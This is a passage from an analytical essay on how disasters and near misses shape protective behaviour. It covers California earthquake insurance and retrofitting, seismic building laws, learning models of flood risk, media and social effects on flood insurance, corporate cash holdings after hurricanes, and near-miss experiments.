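Insurers asked the legislature to repeal the law requiring them to offer earthquake insurance. It refused, and instead created the California Earthquake Authority (CEA), a state-run but privately funded insurer that takes on the earthquake risk for companies that join. Those companies still offer earthquake insurance, but they sell the CEA's policy. Companies with 72% of the homeowners' market had joined when the CEA opened in December 1996.

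The new policy was much worse value for most buyers. The law required the CEA to charge enough to cover the full expected cost of claims, which private companies had arguably not done. The deductible rose to 15%. The policy paid at most $5,000 for belongings and $1,500 for living elsewhere during repairs.

For a wood-frame house insured for $150,000, the yearly premium in 1990 was about $300 to $375, and the owner paid for the first $15,000 of damage. At the rates Roth gives for the later policies, the same amount of insurance cost about $450 a year on good soil and up to $1,050 in a high-risk place, and the owner paid for the first $22,500. Roth notes that a house would usually have to be within 20 miles of the fault, or on poor soil, to suffer enough damage for a claim.

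The CEA expected to sell about 26,600 policies a week in its first year and sold about half that. The share of homeowners with earthquake insurance fell from 33% in 1996 to 17% in 2000, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Coverage Experience Five Year Trend* (2002). The biggest drop came in 1997, when most existing policies were converted to the new ones, which covered less.

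Forgetting alone does not easily explain the timing. Take-up was at least as high almost three years after the earthquake as at the end of 1994, then dropped sharply when the product changed. Fading memories should have produced a gradual decline from 1995. The department nevertheless thought that price and coverage were only part of the explanation, and observed that earthquake insurance dwindles after any major earthquake. It gave no evidence that would separate the effects of price and coverage from this usual decline.

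The share of homes in the Los Angeles area with earthquake insurance fell from about 40% in 1994, the year of the Northridge earthquake, to about 16% by 2014, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *More Californians risk financial catastrophe 20 years after Northridge earthquake*. The statewide rate fell from about 33% to 11%. Insurance covered half of the $20 billion of damage to homes in 1994, but would have covered $6 billion out of $26 billion if the same earthquake had struck again in 2014.

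The CEA's chief executive blamed "out-of-sight and out-of-mind" thinking and misunderstandings about the insurance. An insurer has an obvious interest in blaming something other than its prices, but the CEA had a point. Few former customers had come back, even though it had cut its rates by about 45% over 15 years and, since 1999, had again offered a 10% deductible and up to $100,000 for belongings. Higher prices explain why people left in 1997 much better than why so few returned. Higher rebuilding costs may have offset some of the rate cuts, and households that had dropped their cover had little to prompt them to reconsider. No earthquake since Northridge had done comparable damage in a California city, so fading memory may also have mattered more in these later years than in 1997.

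Take-up has since recovered a little. The share of residential policies in the state with earthquake cover rose from 10.2% in 2015 to 12.5% in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*, published in July 2026. For homeowners alone, the 2025 share was 15.2%. In the last year of that period, however, the CEA's policies fell from 1,000,249 to 968,479. Its member companies were selling fewer home policies of any kind, and the share with earthquake cover stayed at 11%.

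### Evidence against a large spike

More recent earthquakes have produced only small increases. After a moderate earthquake near La Habra in 2014, the CEA's website had 8,300 visits on the Monday and 4,900 on the Thursday, compared with fewer than 2,000 on a normal weekday, according to United Policyholders' *Recent quakes push interest sales of policies in California*. In July 2019, when two large earthquakes struck near the desert town of Ridgecrest, the CEA gained more than 23,000 policies, according to the news report *Demand for earthquake insurance increase in July to near record numbers*. This was the second-largest monthly gain in the CEA's history, but only about 2% of its policies. The largest came in September 2017, after hurricanes in the southeastern United States, earthquakes in Mexico and wildfires in California, so some buyers may have been reacting to disasters in general.

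*Essays on the Demand for Catastrophe Insurance* (Lin 2014) measures the response more systematically, comparing insurance take-up across zip codes using reports of where people felt shaking between 2004 and 2011. Take-up rose slightly in the year after an earthquake, but the increase was gone after one year. It lasted for less time than any of the increases estimated after floods.

However, the earthquakes Lin studied were mostly mild for the people who felt them. California had no disaster on the scale of Northridge or Loma Prieta in those years, and feeling a house shake is very different from having to pay for repairs. A fairer comparison would be with towns that were near a flood but stayed dry, where insurance take-up rose by only 2 or 3%. Someone whose house shakes without damage may even conclude that the house is safe.

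Lin also finds that people in more dangerous places were more likely to buy from the CEA, which charged the same rate across broad areas regardless of local hazard. Palm and Hodgson had found no such link twenty years earlier. The two studies measure hazard differently and cover different periods, but Lin's result suggests that some buyers respond to a permanent danger even without a recent earthquake.

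Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues (2019), in *California earthquake insurance unpopularity*, argue that price matters far more than beliefs about risk. They model the share of homeowners who buy insurance as

$t = \left(\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{K}{P}\right)^{1/\beta}$

up to a maximum of 100%. $r$ is the yearly chance, as homeowners see it, that a destructive earthquake will hit their home. $K$ is the value of the home, $P$ is the annual premium, and $\beta$ measures how much people dislike risk. Take-up rises when people think an earthquake is likelier, and falls when the premium takes a bigger share of the home's value.

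The model fits take-up from 1997 to 2016 best when $r$ is 0.027% and $\beta$ is 0.93. With an average home insured for $604,124 and an average premium of $980, these values give a take-up of 14%. Pothon and colleagues use maps of past earthquakes to estimate the true yearly chance at 0.038%. Using that figure for $r$ raises take-up only to 21%. If homeowners' beliefs stayed the same, the average premium would have to fall to $310 for half of them to buy insurance, and to about $160 for all of them to buy it. Premiums that low would not cover future claims.

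They then work backward to infer how beliefs have changed since 1926. Some earthquakes raised the perceived risk, but Loma Prieta had no visible effect. They suggest this was because concern was already high after several years of frequent earthquakes, and because many policyholders canceled after finding how little they received once the deductible was subtracted.

This conflicts with Palm's surveys, which show take-up rising in every county surveyed between 1989 and 1990. The method may partly explain the difference. Pothon and colleagues infer beliefs from statewide insurance premiums per resident and ignore any yearly change smaller than 15.5%. Santa Clara County had about a twentieth of California's population, so even a large increase there would barely have moved the statewide figure. Loma Prieta struck in October, so the response could also have been split between two calendar years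 and missed the threshold in both.

The method also counts changes in supply as changes in belief. For example, it treats the 1995 law that allowed policies with less coverage as a 23% fall in perceived risk, when the policies themselves had become less attractive. For the years after 1996, the model assumes that beliefs stayed constant and attributes every change in take-up to price, so it can't test whether people were forgetting Northridge. The estimate of 14 to 21% is more useful, because it suggests that even perfectly informed homeowners would mostly stay uninsured at current prices. If so, reminding people of past earthquakes could raise take-up by half at most, unless they came to overestimate the danger.

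### Strengthening homes

Few Californians strengthened their houses, even though the work doesn't need yearly renewal as insurance does. In 1974, 12% of homeowners surveyed in earthquake-prone areas had taken any measure to reduce damage. In the four counties surveyed in 1989, 5 to 9% had. After Loma Prieta, few residents of the affected area did anything, and those who did mostly made minor changes such as fixing furniture to the wall, according to *Should Society Deal with the Earthquake Problem?* (Kunreuther, Doherty and Kleffner, 1992). The most common reason people gave for not acting was cost.

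In the article's example, bracing an older one-story house so that it does not slide off its foundation costs about $1,500 and saves about $27,500 if the house would otherwise have moved. If a family puts the chance of a strong local earthquake at 1 in 25 each year, and the chance that it would move the house at 1 in 4, the expected saving is $275 a year. The work pays for itself in about six years, even after discounting later savings at 4% a year, but it looks like a bad deal to someone thinking only about next year.

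Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that some owners rejected worthwhile work because they thought only a year or two ahead. That is plausible, but six years is also about as long as the typical American has lived in the same home. An owner who expects to move sooner needs the buyer to pay extra for the bracing, and Pothon and colleagues note that house prices generally don't reflect earthquake risk. Doing nothing may be reasonable for such an owner.

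Roth reports that in 1993, between 20 and 25% of homeowners in the Bay Area counties of Santa Clara and Contra Costa told Palm's team that they had bolted their house to its foundation, compared with under 10% in the two southern counties. The Bay Area figures were higher than in 1989, although the questions may have differed. If the increase was real, it was proportionally larger than the increase in insurance and took longer than the first few months to appear. Researchers who look only at the year after a disaster could miss this kind of response, since households need time to find a contractor and save the money.

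Households look better prepared in other surveys, mainly because those surveys count easier precautions. Palm reports in *Policy Implications* that most respondents said they had taken some precaution other than insurance. A checklist from a related survey in the mid-1990s included planning an escape route, which costs nothing and doesn't strengthen the house.

Public money for strengthening has been intermittent. After Northridge, the legislature used what remained of the one-year insurance fund for grants and loans to strengthen the homes of poorer households. That program expired after four years. By 2014 the CEA was supporting a trial of cash payments for strengthening foundations in parts of Los Angeles and Oakland. In 2016 it raised its largest discount for strengthened homes from 5% to 20% of the premium.

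### The building laws

After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, California's worst, and the fire that followed, builders, owners and officials largely ignored the danger from shaking. Roth writes that no building code in the state had earthquake provisions until 1933. In March of that year, an earthquake at Long Beach wrecked many schools while their classrooms were empty. A month later, the legislature passed the Field Act, which put the design and construction of public schools under state supervision and is still in force.

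The fault-zone law has also lasted. In March 1972, 13 months after the San Fernando earthquake, the legislature passed the Alquist-Priolo Act to keep large developments, and buildings such as hospitals and schools, away from places where a fault could rupture the ground. Legislators later extended it, requiring sellers from 1975 to tell buyers that a property was in a fault zone. In 1990, the year after the Loma Prieta earthquake, the state also ordered new maps covering strong shaking, landslides and ground that could turn to liquid.

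The disclosure rule survived but did not have much effect on buyers. An early study by Palm found that most people who had recently signed the disclosure form either did not understand it or did not remember it. A law can stay in force for decades without changing what people do, so its survival alone is weak evidence of lasting protection.

The 1971 earthquake brought down buildings at two hospitals, and a 1973 law set stricter standards for new hospital buildings but did not require hospitals to strengthen existing ones. In 1994, after the Northridge earthquake, the legislature gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen or stop using the buildings most likely to collapse, and until 2030 to make sure all their buildings could keep working after an earthquake.

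The state extended the first deadline to 2013 for many hospitals, and later into the 2020s for some. The second deadline was 2030, 36 years after the earthquake that prompted it. In 2024, the state allowed certain small, rural and financially weak hospitals up to three more years to meet it. The governor vetoed a broader delay, so the 2030 deadline remained for other hospitals.

Who pays probably explains much of the difference. Rules for new buildings add to the cost of projects that have not started, and the future occupants have no reason to organize against them. A rule for existing buildings imposes a large cost on current owners, who can ask legislators for more time. According to Nigg (1998), in *The Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake of October 17, 1989*, local officials believed that the earthquake provisions of the state's building code had limited the damage from Loma Prieta.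 That is their opinion, not the result of comparing similar buildings with and without the provisions.

Los Angeles took 21 years after the Northridge earthquake to require owners of older wood-frame buildings with weak ground floors to strengthen them. In the 1994 earthquake, 16 people died in an apartment block whose upper floors collapsed onto a ground floor weakened by garages. The city passed the requirement in 2015, after the seismologist Lucy Jones had spent a year advising the mayor. Owners had seven years from the date of the order to comply, and for most of them that period had ended by 2026. The same ordinance gave owners of older concrete buildings, which can also collapse, 25 years, so their deadlines run into the 2040s.

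## Is the pattern rational learning, forgetting or availability?

A homeowner who consulted the whole local flood record would change their estimate of the risk only slightly after one more flood. Flood insurance take-up jumps too much and falls back too fast for most people to be doing this. They evidently give recent disasters more weight than old ones, but the reason is less clear. Some may forget old floods. Some may think that floods decades ago have little to do with the risk today, or may have moved to town since the last one. Others may rely on the availability heuristic and find old floods harder to picture. The reason matters because a reminder that helps people who have forgotten would do nothing for people who already take every flood into account.

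### Learning from the whole record

Gallagher compares two models of how a homeowner might estimate the yearly chance of a flood. In full-information Bayesian learning, the homeowner starts with a rough belief and updates it using every year on record, with each year counting equally:

$E[p \mid S_t, t] = \frac{S_t + \alpha}{t + \alpha + \beta}$

Here $p$ is the true yearly chance of a flood, which the homeowner doesn't know, and $E[p \mid S_t, t]$ is the homeowner's estimate of it after $t$ recorded years, $S_t$ of which had a flood. The starting belief, or prior, is equivalent to having already seen $\alpha + \beta$ years, $\alpha$ of them with a flood. The starting estimate is therefore $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and new records change it less when $\alpha + \beta$ is larger. The model assumes that the chance is the same every year and that one flood doesn't make another more or less likely.

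Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 4.5, so the prior is worth five years and the starting estimate is 10%. The town has 50 years of records with five floods, which gives an estimate of 5.5/55, still 10%. If the town floods the next year, the estimate rises to 6.5/56, or 11.6%. If it stays dry, the estimate falls to 5.5/56, or 9.8%. The two estimates differ by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points. After nine more dry years, they differ by 1/65, or 1.5 points.

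By then the flooded town's estimate is back at exactly 10%, even though residents have forgotten nothing. A similar town that had no flood would have lowered its estimate to 8.5%. An event study measures the difference between the two towns, so full-information learning produces a small rise that hardly fades.

### Giving old floods less weight

Discounted learning uses the same formula but shrinks the older years:

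$E[p \mid S'_t, t'] = \frac{S'_t + \alpha}{t' + \alpha + \beta}, \quad S'_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} y_s\,\delta^{\,t-s}, \quad t' = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \delta^{\,t-s}$

$y_s$ is 1 if year $s$ had a flood and 0 if it did not. $\delta$ is the discount factor. A year $k$ years in the past has weight $\delta^k$ in both the flood count, $S'_t$, and the year count, $t'$. When $\delta$ is 1, every year has equal weight and the model is the same as full-information learning.

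With $\delta$ at 0.8, last year counts 80% as much as this year, and a year a decade ago counts 11% as much. The weights never add up to more than five years, however long the record is. With the same prior as before, the denominator is about ten, so a new flood raises the estimate by about 10 percentage points. The difference the flood makes then shrinks by a fifth every year.

| Years since flood | Effect on the estimate, full information | Effect on the estimate, $\delta = 0.8$ |
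|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If the previous flood was several decades ago, the new one raises the discounted estimate from 5% to 15%. If the true chance is 10%, this homeowner underestimates the risk before the flood and overestimates it just after. The estimate falls back to 10% about three years later.

### Which model fits flood insurance

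Gallagher entered each county's record of declared floods since 1958 into both models and calculated how homeowners' estimated chance of a flood would have changed from year to year, trying many values of $\delta$. He then checked how well those changes matched the actual changes in take-up before and after floods. Since nobody knows what homeowners believed at the start, he tried priors based on the national flood rate, the state's rate and the county's own rate, and he varied the strength of the county prior.

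The full-information model fit poorly because it generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. For every prior that gave an acceptable fit, the best value of $\delta$ was below 1.

Gallagher also simulated a town where people know only about the floods that have happened since they moved in. He used the average rate at which people moved into American counties, 5.5% a year. Discounting still gave the best fit, but for many priors the data no longer ruled out a $\delta$ of 1. Take-up could therefore rise and fall in this way even if all residents gave equal weight to every flood since they moved in.

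In the worked example, a family that arrived four years before the flood has a record of only five years, including the flood year. The flood raises its estimate by 1/10, the same 10 points as in the discounted model. Nine years later, the flood still raises that family's estimate by 1/19, or about 5 points. By then, about 40% of the households from the time of the flood would have left, and their replacements never saw it. If all the original households were like this family, the average effect across the town would be about 3 points.

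Gallagher accepts that the availability heuristic fits the same data. A $\delta$ below 1 might mean that people deliberately judge old floods irrelevant, forget them, or find them harder to picture as time passes. All three would produce the same take-up curve, so we can't tell from the curve which is correct.

Full-information learning explains behavior better when a hazard is new. Gallagher cites Lucas Davis's study of house prices near a cluster of cancer cases, in which the full-information model could fit the response as more cases became public. In the worked example, if there were no earlier records, the first flood would raise the estimate by 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, and almost 7 points would remain nine years later. This large, slowly fading effect resembles the lasting rise in take-up that Petkov and Ortega found just outside New York's flood zone, where many people had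 probably never been flooded before.

### What would separate the explanations

The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about reminders, turnover and repeated disasters.

| Account | A reminder of past disasters | Newcomers replace residents | The same disaster happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information learning | No effect | No effect, if newcomers look up the record | A slightly smaller rise each time |
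| Forgetting | Restores what people have lost | Little effect, since all memories are short | A similar rise each time |
| Newcomers without a history | Helps newcomers only | A faster decline | Long-term residents respond less, newcomers strongly |
| Availability | A brief rise, if the reminder is vivid | A faster decline, unless newcomers can easily picture a flood | A new rise, perhaps weaker as the event becomes familiar |

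A reminder of the full record could also reduce protection. In the worked example, the homeowner who discounts old floods thinks the risk is 15% just after a flood and close to 5% many years later. Showing them 50 years of records would move either estimate toward 10%, so they would worry less soon after a flood and more a decade later.

The accounts also differ on how people respond to disasters elsewhere. A rational learner would consider how much a flood elsewhere reveals about the risk at home. Under the availability heuristic, a flood that is easy to picture could raise concern even if it reveals nothing about that risk.

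### Floods on television and among friends

After a flood, undamaged communities in the same television market also buy more insurance. In the year of the flood, take-up rises by 7.9% in flooded counties and by 3.1% in dry counties that receive the same local news, and the rise in the dry counties lasts six years. American television markets can be very large. The one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada, which means many viewers see floods that are far from their homes.

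Within a television market, distance from the flood makes no difference to insurance take-up. Once Gallagher accounts for television, living near a flood has little effect, except in the county right beside the flooded area. Stations in markets with a declared flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Take-up in communities that were not flooded also rose more when the flood covered a larger share of the market.

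Gallagher then looked for the county in each market whose flood history was most similar to that of the viewer's own county. If two counties have flooded in almost the same years for half a century, they probably face similar risks, so a flood in one should matter to people in the other. But homeowners responded no more strongly when the most similar county flooded than when it stayed dry.

This favors availability over careful learning, although television viewers could also be learning about insurance rather than risk. A news story about uninsured families with ruined houses would be useful even to viewers far from the flood if they did not know that flood cover was sold separately. It is less clear why that lesson would wear off after six years, unless the people who learned it moved away.

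Personal ties have a similar effect. Hu (2022), in *Social interactions and households' flood insurance decisions*, found that households buy 1 to 5% more flood insurance when friends who live far away are flooded. They also respond when those friends are exposed to flood insurance campaigns, so the effect may partly come from friends passing on advice about insurance. Another study, described by the University of Illinois, found 81,000 extra sign-ups over three years in counties that had not flooded, with a larger increase in counties that had closer social ties to the flooded areas. The researchers saw no sign that people had overreacted and bought too much.

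The amount of attention alone does not predict purchases well. Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up*, matched 38,129 flood-related Twitter posts to county insurance records from 2014 to 2018. Counties with fewer posts than usual during a flood were less likely to gain policies, as one would expect if availability drove purchases. But counties with fewer posts than usual in the months after a flood were more likely to gain them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The links were modest, and the analysis does not show causation.

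Gallagher found that cheap and expensive floods have equal effects, and he takes this to mean that homeowners are learning how often floods happen, not how much damage they do. The finding fits poorly with the idea that people judge risk by what they can easily picture, because a catastrophe should then affect them more than a minor flood. However, his test was too coarse to isolate catastrophes.

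*Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does*, an Italian study, proposes that where sellers don't have to disclose flood risk, buyers identify dangerous areas from the memory of major historical floods, and a single ordinary flood may hardly change their views. The study offers this as a complement to availability. It would mean that a community can keep using a very old disaster to judge risk if that disaster was bad enough, which discounting past disasters at a fixed yearly rate does not allow.

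### Newcomers, or the same people changing their minds

If newcomers cause the decline, it should be faster in communities with more of them. Gallagher divides communities by whether their population grew or shrank between 1990 and 2007. Take-up jumps by the same amount in both groups after a flood. It then falls quickly in the growing communities but stays fairly flat at the higher level in the shrinking ones.

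A second test does not support the idea. Using tax records of people moving between counties, Gallagher finds no significant difference between counties with many arrivals and counties with few, although the estimated effects are somewhat larger where few people arrive. Differences in housing and economies could explain the contrast between growing and shrinking towns, but county figures may be too coarse to show what happens in one flooded town. Turnover probably contributes, particularly since research mentioned earlier found that new owners were less likely to insure than the sellers.

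Records that follow the same policyholder can show whether people also change their own behavior. In Florida, homeowners' policies cover wind damage, and Citizens, the state-backed insurer, sells them to owners of high-risk homes. In *Demand for Windstorm Insurance Coverage and the Representative Heuristic*, Nyce, Eckles and colleagues (2017) studied new Citizens policies bought between 2005 and 2007. People bought more policies and higher coverage limits after losses, and recent losses had more effect than older ones.

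The same researchers then tracked about a million Citizens policies from 2002 to 2008, a period that included violent hurricane seasons in 2004 and 2005, followed by calmer years. According to the University of Georgia's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*, the larger a homeowner's loss, the lower the deductible they chose at the next renewal. As time passed after the claim, they tended to buy less cover. Newcomers cannot explain changes that the same household made from one renewal to the next.

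Some of these homeowners may have learned how much a deductible can cost them. A family that has just paid thousands of dollars before its insurance paid anything has good reason to choose a lower deductible, even if it thinks another storm is no likelier than before. But this doesn't easily explain why the effect faded, because a lesson about deductibles should last.

The researchers explain their results by the representativeness heuristic, in which people treat a short recent stretch as typical of the long run. Volkman-Wise (2015), in *Representativeness and managing catastrophe risk*, works out how this would affect insurance purchases. Before a disaster, people would buy too little insurance, and might buy none even at a subsidized price. Afterward, they would buy more than people who judge the risk correctly, even if the policy is overpriced.

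Under representativeness, which is close to discounted learning with a low $\delta$, homeowners take each year without a hurricane as evidence that the risk is lower than they thought. If availability is the cause instead, they infer nothing from a quiet year, but the last hurricane becomes harder to picture. Researchers cannot tell these two explanations apart from insurance records, which show only what people bought.

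### Companies near a hurricane

Company managers have more information than most homeowners and more reason to use it. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied how much cash American companies held after 15 major hurricanes between 1989 and 2008. Cash is a fair measure of concern because companies keep it partly to survive sudden losses. They compared companies headquartered just outside the disaster area, which had escaped by chance, to companies farther away.

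The nearby companies raised their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average. Cash rose for a year after the hurricane and then returned to normal over the following year. At the peak, managers were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their financial filings, but this increase had also disappeared after two years. Dessaint and Matray estimate the effect for the same company under the same manager, so manager turnover is not the cause.

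Their main argument against rational learning is that the extra cash disappeared too quickly: it was gone after 21 months. If managers had been unaware of the risk, they should have raised their cash permanently once they discovered it. If they had known about the risk but were unsure how likely it was, they should have cut their cash only slowly during quiet years, because major hurricanes are so rare that one or two years without one are almost no evidence of a lower risk.

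A discount factor could reproduce that speed only if it were extremely low. $\delta$ would need to be about 0.3 for the effect to shrink in 21 months as much as it does in nine years when $\delta$ is 0.8. A manager with that discount factor would in effect be using less than a year and a half of records. Forgetting is also an unconvincing explanation, since few managers could forget a nearby hurricane in two years. It seems more likely that their attention moves on to other problems.

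Dessaint and Matray also considered whether the hurricane had affected the nearby companies indirectly, for instance by disrupting their customers. They found no change in sales or income that would explain the extra cash. Companies in hurricane-prone areas far from the storm also increased their cash holdings, as did American companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. A foreign earthquake could hardly have disrupted all of these American companies, and it reveals little about their own earthquake risk.

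Their estimate of how badly managers overreacted is less persuasive. A company hit by a hurricane loses about $14 million in market value, and neighboring companies set aside nearly that much although they had only a 6% chance of being hit. But a reserve has to be large enough to cover the loss if it happens, whatever the probability. The better evidence of a mistake is that investors valued the extra cash at less than they otherwise would, and that managers soon stopped holding it.

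Managers responded to the first and second hurricane nearby but not to later ones, whereas in Gallagher's data, homeowners' insurance take-up rises after a second flood much as it did after the first. Dessaint and Matray think a repeated event attracts less attention because it is less unusual. That could be true of companies that escaped each time, whose experience differs from that of homeowners whose town flooded again. The lack of response to later hurricanes does not fit discounted learning, in which the third hurricane should have as much effect as the first if enough time has passed.

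### Experiences that last for decades

The effects of some experiences fade much more slowly. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used American household finance surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock market returns. Those who had experienced low returns over their lives were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own stocks and more pessimistic about future returns. If they owned stocks, they put less of their money in them.

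People surveyed in the same year could all look up the same stock market history. Malmendier and Nagel found that they still invested according to the part they had lived through, even after accounting for age, household characteristics and the year. This suggests that people can ignore old events even when the information is easy to find.

Generations differ in other ways, and people who grew up in hard times may just be more cautious. However, general caution would not easily explain why low bond returns made people less likely to own bonds in particular. More recent returns had stronger effects, as in discounted learning, but the study covers whole lifetimes, while a flood affects insurance for only a few years. The effects of a long slump may last longer because people experience it year after year, while a flood is over in a few days.

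### Experiments with information and reminders

In experiments, researchers can change what people experience or know without waiting for a disaster. Dessaint and Matray cite laboratory studies from the late 1970s in which people neglected small probabilities in one setting and overestimated them in another, where the outcome drew their attention. This is roughly the pattern before and after a flood, though laboratory participants don't risk losing their homes.

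Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, had farmers play insurance games that included simulated disasters and then offered them actual weather insurance. The games raised purchases by 46% but did not change how likely the farmers thought a disaster was. Cai and Song attribute the increase to the experience itself. If so, a disaster may lead people to buy insurance without changing their estimate of the risk, and any model that explains take-up only through that estimate is incomplete.

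Telling farmers the probability of a payout also strongly increased purchases. Among farmers who both played the game and were told the probability, the information had the larger effect. So a plain number can work at least as well as a vivid experience, which availability alone would not predict.

Understanding the product may also affect how long the response lasts. *Subsidy Policies and Insurance Demand* (Cai, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) reports a two-year experiment on weather insurance in which households with financial education learned once from receiving a payout and then bought more insurance permanently. Households that understood insurance poorly kept changing their decisions in response to the latest disaster or payout. Some of the decay after floods could therefore come from people who never fully understood what they were buying and see a year without a claim as a wasted premium.

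Information can also reduce concern. Hopkins and Hyde (2026), in *How do risk perceptions change with new information?*, surveyed 815 residents of flood-prone coastal counties in the southeastern United States. Seeing flood maps lowered residents' estimates of their home's ten-year flood risk by an average of 38% (margin of error 13 to 56%) and made them less worried. If they had been overestimating the risk, this was an improvement. But flood maps can also falsely reassure people, as they seem to have done around New York before Sandy.

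Hopkins and Hyde also followed 436 of the residents through the 2018 hurricane season. People who had experienced a flood before the first survey became more worried between surveys than people who had not. A standard Bayesian learner would already have accounted for the earlier flood by the first survey. Hopkins and Hyde suggest that people absorb such an experience gradually. Alternatively, the 2018 storms may have reminded them of their own flood, which would fit availability. The result concerns reported worry over a short period and does not show whether these residents bought or kept insurance.

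### When it is reasonable to discount the past

Old events should count for less when the hazard has changed. If builders have paved over the land beside a river, for example, earlier records are a poor guide to how often the river will flood. Giving old events less weight also makes sense if floods come in runs, because a recent flood would then be evidence that another was likely.

Neither condition seems to explain the behavior of American homeowners before 2007. Gallagher tested whether declared floods came in runs and found that they did not. He also treats each community's risk as constant from 1958 to 2007, partly because federal mapmakers revised very few of their maps then. This is weak evidence, since the maps may just have been out of date. The evidence is better for hurricanes. Dessaint and Matray find no trend since 1850 in the number striking the American mainland, which has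 averaged two a year, and no sign that one hurricane makes another more likely soon afterward.

The climate is now changing, so some discounting is more reasonable than it was. But a risk that drifts over several decades might justify a $\delta$ of perhaps 0.98 rather than 0.8. In the worked example, a new flood would then raise the estimate by less than 3 points instead of 10. Steep discounting would suit a hazard that changes within a few years, such as attacks on computer systems whose software is often replaced.

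Gallagher argues that discounting old floods probably leads homeowners to underestimate their risk and buy too little insurance. But dropping a policy is not always a mistake. Most homeowners in his data paid 30 to 40% more than their expected claims, and someone who estimated the risk accurately could reasonably decide that the price was too high. It would still be unreasonable to treat a few dry years as proof of safety, because a town with a 10% chance of flooding each year will go without a flood in more than half of all six-year periods.

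## Do near misses and false alarms raise or lower protection?

In experiments, near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, tend to make people protect themselves less. After hearing that past hurricanes missed, people buy less insurance and are less willing to evacuate than people who hear nothing about past storms. The effect largely disappears when the account stresses how close the storms came to causing harm. There is less evidence from real storms and fires, and it is more mixed.

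The studies of floods and earthquakes can't show whether near misses and false alarms raise or lower protection, because they mostly concern events that did a lot of damage. Many threats do little or no harm, as when a hurricane turns out to sea or a bomb fails to go off. Some of the earlier evidence does involve people who escaped, such as the dry towns that bought more flood insurance and the companies near hurricanes that held extra cash. But in those cases, unlike in a near miss that hurts nobody, people nearby had suffered real losses and there were wrecked houses to film.

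### What a miss should teach

A harmless near miss shows that the threat is real, but it is also one more case in which the threat did no damage. Suppose a homeowner thinks, based on ten years of records, that a hurricane threatens the town one year in ten. The homeowner also thinks that half of those hurricanes would damage the house, but bases this on only two storms, one of which did damage. The yearly chance of damage is then 5%.

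A hurricane now approaches and misses. The homeowner has seen two threats in 11 years and damage from one storm in three, so the estimated yearly chance of damage rises to 2/11 × 1/3, or 6.1%. If the first belief about how often storms come had been based on 100 years of records, the estimate would fall to 11/101 × 1/3, or 3.6%. A miss should reassure someone who already knew how often storms come but had little idea how often they do damage.

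So buying less protection after a near miss isn't necessarily a mistake. To show that it is, researchers have to tell people the odds and see whether the near miss still affects how much they buy.

### Experiments with storms that missed

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) did this in the second of two experiments in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the first, about 100 people imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. Some were MBA students and others had a particular interest in risk. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes three groups: one was told nothing about near misses, one was told of a near miss the year before, and one was told of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

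People given near-miss information were less likely to buy insurance, including those with an interest in risk and natural disasters, and some chose no insurance at all, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. If participants were split evenly, each group had only about 33 people, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

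The second experiment asked people whether they would evacuate as a hurricane approached, and varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. Participants didn't need to work out the odds from past storms, so the reasonable learning in the homeowner example does not easily explain their choices. Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that a near miss makes the consequences of a hurricane seem milder without changing how likely people think it is. If so, the availability heuristic can also reduce concern when the example that comes to mind is a storm that did no damage.

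People can interpret the same near miss in two ways. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe from mudslides. Dillon calls this a resilient near miss. The owner may also conclude that the mudslide would have destroyed the house without the tree, which makes it a vulnerable near miss.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested two ways of interpreting a near miss, using decisions about a cruise, an oil rig and a household facing a hurricane. People took more risks when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost happened.

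In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) found that people who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who learned of no near miss or of one with obvious signs of damage. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Dillon and Tinsley think the optimism explains the choices, but the experiment varied only the near miss, so another feeling that changed along with the optimism could explain them instead.

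Presenting a near miss as a sign of vulnerability mainly cancels the false reassurance it might otherwise give. People who hear this alarming version are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss, so it may prevent a drop in protection without producing a spike. All of these experiments used hypothetical stories, and participants did not actually pay insurance premiums or leave home.

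### The foam strikes before Columbia

Organizations can make the same error even with much more information. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the best-documented example.

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken through the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, very hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside.

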